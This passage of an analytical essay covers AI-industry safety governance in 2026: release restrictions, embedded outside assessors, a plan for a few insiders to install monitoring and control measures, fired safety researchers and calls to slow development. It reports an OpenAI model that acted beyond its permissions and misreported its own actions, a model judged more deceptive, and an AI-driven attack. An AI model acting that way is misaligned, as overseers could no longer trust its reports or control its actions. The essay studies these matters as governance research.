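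On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted about two months. A developer with a seven-month lead can wait two months and stay ahead, so this case fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader that knows its position chooses as much safety as its lead allows. The case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done with a rival one month behind. But the restriction came before the July attack and lost Anthropic sales, although a wave of break-ins using its newest model would also have hurt the company.

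OpenAI did something similar four months later, after an incident of its own. On August 7 it said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had also stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after the attack. On August 28 it restarted the large run it had held back longest.

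Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI announced another pause on August 18, Anthropic was still insisting that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. That may have been true, since the attack had come from OpenAI's models. Yet in September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Evidently, when one company pauses, its closest rival doesn't immediately do the same, which is roughly what Gan's model predicts.

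OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early that September and shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, before the end of the month. The new model had been due in October, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes it as an expected major improvement, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its own actions truthfully.

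A company kept a finished and probably lucrative model off the market because of an alignment test. This seems to be direct evidence against the worry that developers will release whatever they have. OpenAI had prepared for such a decision, at least for internal use, by introducing an alignment test with GPT-6 Astra that a model has to pass before staff can use it.

OpenAI's decision to wait also has less flattering explanations. An assistant that opens applications without permission and then misreports what it did is a bad product, and business customers would have noticed. The test results therefore gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, which it would not have had if the misalignment were hidden. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the company went without the improvement for only a few weeks. Several states were also investigating the company.

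In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make that decision. Nothing would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model if its leaders had judged the results differently. This is a fair objection to relying on voluntary restraint, though Jackson accepts that OpenAI did show restraint.

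### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access" without waiting for its rivals. The assessors would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. By September 12 Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

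Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews between August 12 and October 29 and took no payment. Anthropic announced the wider arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have access much like that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of how it designs its models.

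OpenAI took until November 16 to announce its version, a set of pilot projects with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. One of the four, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, confirms this in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Another is Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six. The terms differ a good deal:

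| | Length | Main limit on what the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Ongoing | Anthropic may remove some kinds of confidential information |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Four months | Nothing from talks with staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

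OpenAI can also ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information. Apollo says that OpenAI can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and both may tell readers how the removals affected their conclusions.

Transluce will see at least one internal model. It can report its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full text, but not to the public. That limit would cover a case very like the July attack, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that carried out most of it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses that attack to argue that outsiders must see models long before release, because a check of the finished product would have come too late.

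Anthropic's arrangement has already shown that a company can withhold a lot of evidence without having a veto. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. For this study, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing.

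A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the missing parts. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to supply them and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason was that publishing methods that speed up AI could make a race worse, which is a respectable reason, though withholding them also protects the company's lead.

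Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few people and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. For some other assessors, funding is a problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Anderson's software sellers, who chose and paid their own evaluators, looked for lenient ones. METR, however, takes no fee, and it told readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence, which a captive assessor would not do.

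OpenAI, a rival, copied the promise within days and delivered a weaker form of it about two months later. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done even this much "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything".

### Pressure short of a law

That last remark is true only in a narrow sense. OpenAI presents its assessors as a way to keep its promises under the White House Accord. It announced the assessors on the day California sued it over the July attack. The lawsuit can't have caused the agreements, because Transluce had announced its own agreement three days earlier, but OpenAI had known for months that state governments were asking questions. News that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out the day before company leaders signed the Accord. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike lawsuits.

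Existing laws also had some influence, though they didn't require these particular measures. A developer that must describe its safeguards to a regulator has a reason to adopt meaningful ones. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the basic requirements of California's law and the European code of practice.

Outside review began before the attack. Early in 2026, METR ran an exercise with several developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. METR mentioned non-public details only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and companies could remove even those. The arrangements made since July give assessors more access and clearer rights to tell readers what is missing. Developers were willing to admit outside assessors without a scandal, but it seems to have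 taken a scandal, and perhaps the prospect of new laws, to get better terms.

This affects how the cases bear on the dependence claim. Human-feedback training, the early filters and the Mythos restriction count mostly toward u, the unforced use in the earlier formula. If a company gave outsiders access because it expected a law or hoped to prevent one, that counts at least partly toward g, the use that governance adds, even though no law had passed. The company may also withdraw that access once a law seems less likely.

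It is also uncertain how many other developers will use the assessors. The Accord's other signatories have promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign it.

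## What people inside the companies say and can get done

Engineers decide many details of how a company trains, tests and runs its models. If a few of them worry about misalignment, they may be able to install safeguards that no law requires and no customer or chief executive has asked for. A company could therefore end up using a safety technique even if its leaders care little about safety.

### Ten worried employees

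*Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, sets out this route in detail and describes four levels of commitment to safety that a developer might have. The most cautious developer would want less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AI tried hard to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can meet this standard while competing with other developers. A reasonable developer in a great hurry would take some of the same measures, but less carefully. An unreasonable one in a hurry would be bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Finally, a developer in a war for survival might fear defeat as much as an AI takeover.

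The ten people work for the unreasonable developer, which occasionally mentions AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Like many start-ups, it leaves employees who take initiative fairly free to act. But the ten have little influence, and can only make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

Their measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also put almost no burden on colleagues, who will get rid of anything that makes their own work harder. They can be complex if only the team has to deal with the complexity. For example, the ten could build elaborate software to search the records of what the company's AI agents did the day before. But if every engineer had to get approval before starting an agent, colleagues would probably drop the rule by the end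 of the first busy week.

Greenblatt, who helped develop these ideas, later guessed that a small team like this could considerably reduce the risk, as described earlier.

### Research that ten people could use

If this future is likely, some outside research becomes more valuable. Shlegeris expects far more of the people who worry about catastrophe to work outside the careless company than inside it. Those outside could develop techniques that the ten people inside can import and run on a small budget.

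An example with the filters that Anthropic developed shows how much cost matters here. Suppose that a company uses half of its computing power to serve customers. The version from January 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, so filtering every exchange would take about 12% of the company's total computing power. A team with 3% could cover a quarter of the exchanges. The version from a year later added about 1%, so filtering everything would take only 0.5% of the total. The large developers that already had filters could afford either version, but for a team of ten the cheaper one makes full coverage possible. (The filters would still be a burden on colleagues, because they sometimes block a legitimate customer.)

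The best division of labour also depends on who is ahead. If one careless company leads, Shlegeris suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritise research the leader can adopt over reducing the risk from their own systems. If several companies are equally advanced and some are careless, the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company, because people elsewhere can do the research that benefits everyone.

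### Whether ten people could do that much

Several commenters thought the plan was too hopeful. Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, objected that almost anything useful affects someone else's work. Even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter added that engineers at a fast-moving company leave a system alone once it barely works, so anyone who wants to change it needs to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

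A defender of the plan answered that the ten would deal mostly with the company's internal systems, and that Google's production systems are more complicated than most. Rohin made one exception, for software that checks the records of internal AI use after the fact. It would slow down few people, and the team could combine it with analyses the company wanted anyway. Someone else pointed out that safeguards can improve the product, such as by catching tricks that get a model to ignore its rules.

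They also disagreed about computing power. A natural starting point for ten people out of 1,000 researchers is 1% of it. The person who had persuaded Shlegeris to use 3% argued that some of the team's projects, such as monitoring, would look reasonable to people who didn't share its worries. Rohin thought the team would get perhaps 0.3%, since its work would be less valuable to the company than other researchers' work. A better-chosen group might get 1%. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and failed to deliver, so it would be odd to expect that much from a company that cares less. But Rohin thought 0.3% was enough for useful safety work. In the example above, it would be enough to run the filters that use less computing power on 60% of exchanges.

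Another objection was that a company might stop teams from sharing information with each other. The ten would then have to persuade someone in each risky project to do the checking for them. Rohin replied that information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless the organisation works hard to share it. This explanation is less sinister, but the problem is just as serious, as OpenAI's handling of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack showed.

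The company might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Nobody in the discussion answered this concern directly, though a defender of the plan admitted that some of the ten would need political skills unusual among safety researchers.

### Why people left OpenAI

The plan depends on people staying at the companies, but many safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, including Leike, whose reasons appear above. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company had raised awareness of the risks and helped pioneer the science of testing AI for catastrophic risks (reposted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*).

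Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI there had left. He suspected that many of them shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building human-level AI but wasn't ready for the consequences. He also described a chilling effect on people who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish.

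Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI that advised on preparing for such systems. According to Fortune, he left that October after more than six years, partly because the company had tightened its limits on what he could publish. He also expected people to believe his warnings more readily if he worked elsewhere, since they often dismiss such claims from industry as hype.

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, wrote that systems smarter than their makers would pose control problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. None of these people complained mainly that colleagues had refused to install a particular safeguard. One former OpenAI employee who joined the discussion of Shlegeris's post wanted better security at the company, but had left because the leadership seemed untrustworthy. This person admitted that many policies safety advocates had pushed for, including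 some this person had supported, were mostly for show.

Shlegeris, who has spoken to many people who left AI companies, says that most found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Their departures therefore don't prove that the ten would fail. He usually advises people who are thinking of leaving to stay if the company has very few safety staff, although this depends on their skills. The advice doesn't apply to Anthropic, where he expects many others to implement reasonable techniques. This fits the earlier example of four careful developers and a careless fifth.

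But if the people best able to do this work can't bear to do it for long, the plan will be hard to staff, probably most of all at the careless company.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had been doing much of what Shlegeris's ten would do. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

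OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. But the company didn't directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken, according to a summary of press reports in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

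The three researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside organisation investigating the Hugging Face attack, although he was the technical contact for that investigation. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied giving the press a story about OpenAI's newest models being harder to monitor.

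NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three employees believe they were really fired for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. All three had posted in September about safety or the need to slow down. The timing fits their account, but many of their colleagues had said similar things and kept their jobs. No outside body has published a review of the evidence, so it isn't possible to say who is right.

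In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team. The main reason it gave was that he had shared a document containing confidential information with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the company told him it was firing him instead of warning him because of a memo he had written about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the firing.

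The ten are in danger whichever account is true. Shlegeris wants them to draw on help from outside, and sharing information with outsiders is the part of the job most likely to break a confidentiality rule. If the researchers' version is true, following the rules isn't enough to protect them. Careful employees can protect themselves that way if OpenAI's version is true, though the letter says that policies during the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time".

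Their work on monitoring may also have burdened colleagues. Korbak had helped investigate why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. If the cause is the models' design, fixing it could mean giving up a design that other teams want, and ten people with little influence couldn't insist on that.

### What staff have got adopted

It is hard to find a clear case of a few employees getting a reluctant company to adopt a safety technique, partly because the technique soon looks like ordinary company policy and nobody has much reason to publicise the earlier argument.

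Training on human feedback fits the plan fairly well, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to use it. Chain-of-thought monitoring fits better. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues started a paper, with authors from across the industry, arguing that companies should preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning. By mid-2026 OpenAI was monitoring most of its employees' work with coding agents. This is almost exactly the exception Rohin had allowed, though it isn't clear how much the safety staff influenced the decision. The employees who warned OpenAI's executives before the July attack had much less success.

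Employees have had more success when they acted in large numbers or in public. In 2018, after thousands of Google's staff objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, the company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. OpenAI used to require departing employees to agree never to criticise it or else lose shares they had already earned. It abandoned these terms in May 2024, after Kokotajlo refused to sign and journalists reported them. Neither case involved a safety technique, but both show that a company may change course when it fears losing staff or its reputation.

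Amodei describes a less public form of this pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He names no practice or company, so outsiders can't check this, and the story makes Anthropic look good. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a company could stop hiring everyone who worries about misalignment without much harm to itself, since the best engineers can choose where to work and some of them care about safety.

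### Protection for staff who speak up

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they wanted AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. About half the signatories were anonymous. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they gave few details of what OpenAI had done wrong, although the letter was partly a protest against confidentiality agreements.

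Some of what they asked for is now law. Since January 2026, California has barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the gravest risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's AI safety law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how they are handling the report. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

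California's protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover telling a journalist or a private evaluator such as METR, so it would have done little for Korbak even if his account is accurate. The employee must also have good reason to believe the danger is catastrophic, meaning that it meets the same high threshold of deaths or damage used for incident reports. An engineer who knows only that some tests have no monitor may struggle to meet that standard. Anthropic has proposed federal whistleblower protections as part of a wider law, according to The Decoder.

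These laws make it safer to report a missing safeguard. They don't oblige the company to install it.

### Employees ask for help to slow down

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by early August, and 394 of the eventual signatories worked at OpenAI. The statement warned that AI systems building better AI could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It said each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to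 Pace the Frontier*).

These people know how their companies make decisions, and their jobs, and often the value of their shares, depend on the companies' success. Their description of the pressure is therefore better evidence than an outsider's, but it still isn't very strong. Signing carries little risk when the chief executive has signed or the company approves, and OpenAI itself endorsed the statement. The signatories also asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of those on the first day's list, withheld their names, according to a copy by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

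Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also began to talk about slowing down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

### Amodei's case for binding rules

Amodei's position on regulation changed considerably during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he explains that Anthropic had earlier supported laws requiring only transparency, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed rule might have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control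 and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower progress. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment.

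The essay separates what one company can do alone from what it can't. Anthropic could promise to admit outside assessors without waiting for anyone, though Amodei asked governments to require the same of other developers. For limits on the speed of progress, he wants developers in democratic countries to act together, and he notes that some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal. His November essay outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on AI building its own successors. This fits the partial version of the dependence claim, because Anthropic adopts a measure that barely weakens its competitive position and asks for a rule where acting alone would mean falling behind. But a company can slow down alone, since OpenAI stopped some of its training for weeks after the July attack. The essays are better evidence that companies won't slow down alone for long than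 that they can't.

Critics suspect a different motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei compares the assessors to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank severely. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

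Established companies could certainly gain. A $20 million bill for testing a model would be 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $200 million one. Amodei's size threshold would spare the smallest developers, but not a challenger trying to catch up. A common speed limit could also help the leader stay ahead, and Amodei says openly that coordination would let companies slow down without giving up their commercial advantage.

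However, a company that gains from a rule may still be right that it can't act alone. In the economic models described earlier, firms want a common rule because it protects them from one another. The details of a proposal are better evidence of a company's motive than its support for the proposal. Anthropic's June proposals call for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for assigning them so that companies can't pick the most lenient, according to The Decoder. They would also let a federal law override state laws only if it was at least as strict. A company that wanted rules only for its rivals would have little reason to include these terms. OpenAI's record is less consistent. Before it endorsed the employees' statement, it was among the companies whose lobbying weakened the incident-reporting requirement in New York's law.

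In early September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws wrote to the developers, urging them to work together. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called coordinated efforts to slow down "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. About a week later, Amodei wrote in his essay that some of this would need the government's help. State legislators can't exempt companies from federal competition law, so that help would have to come from Washington.
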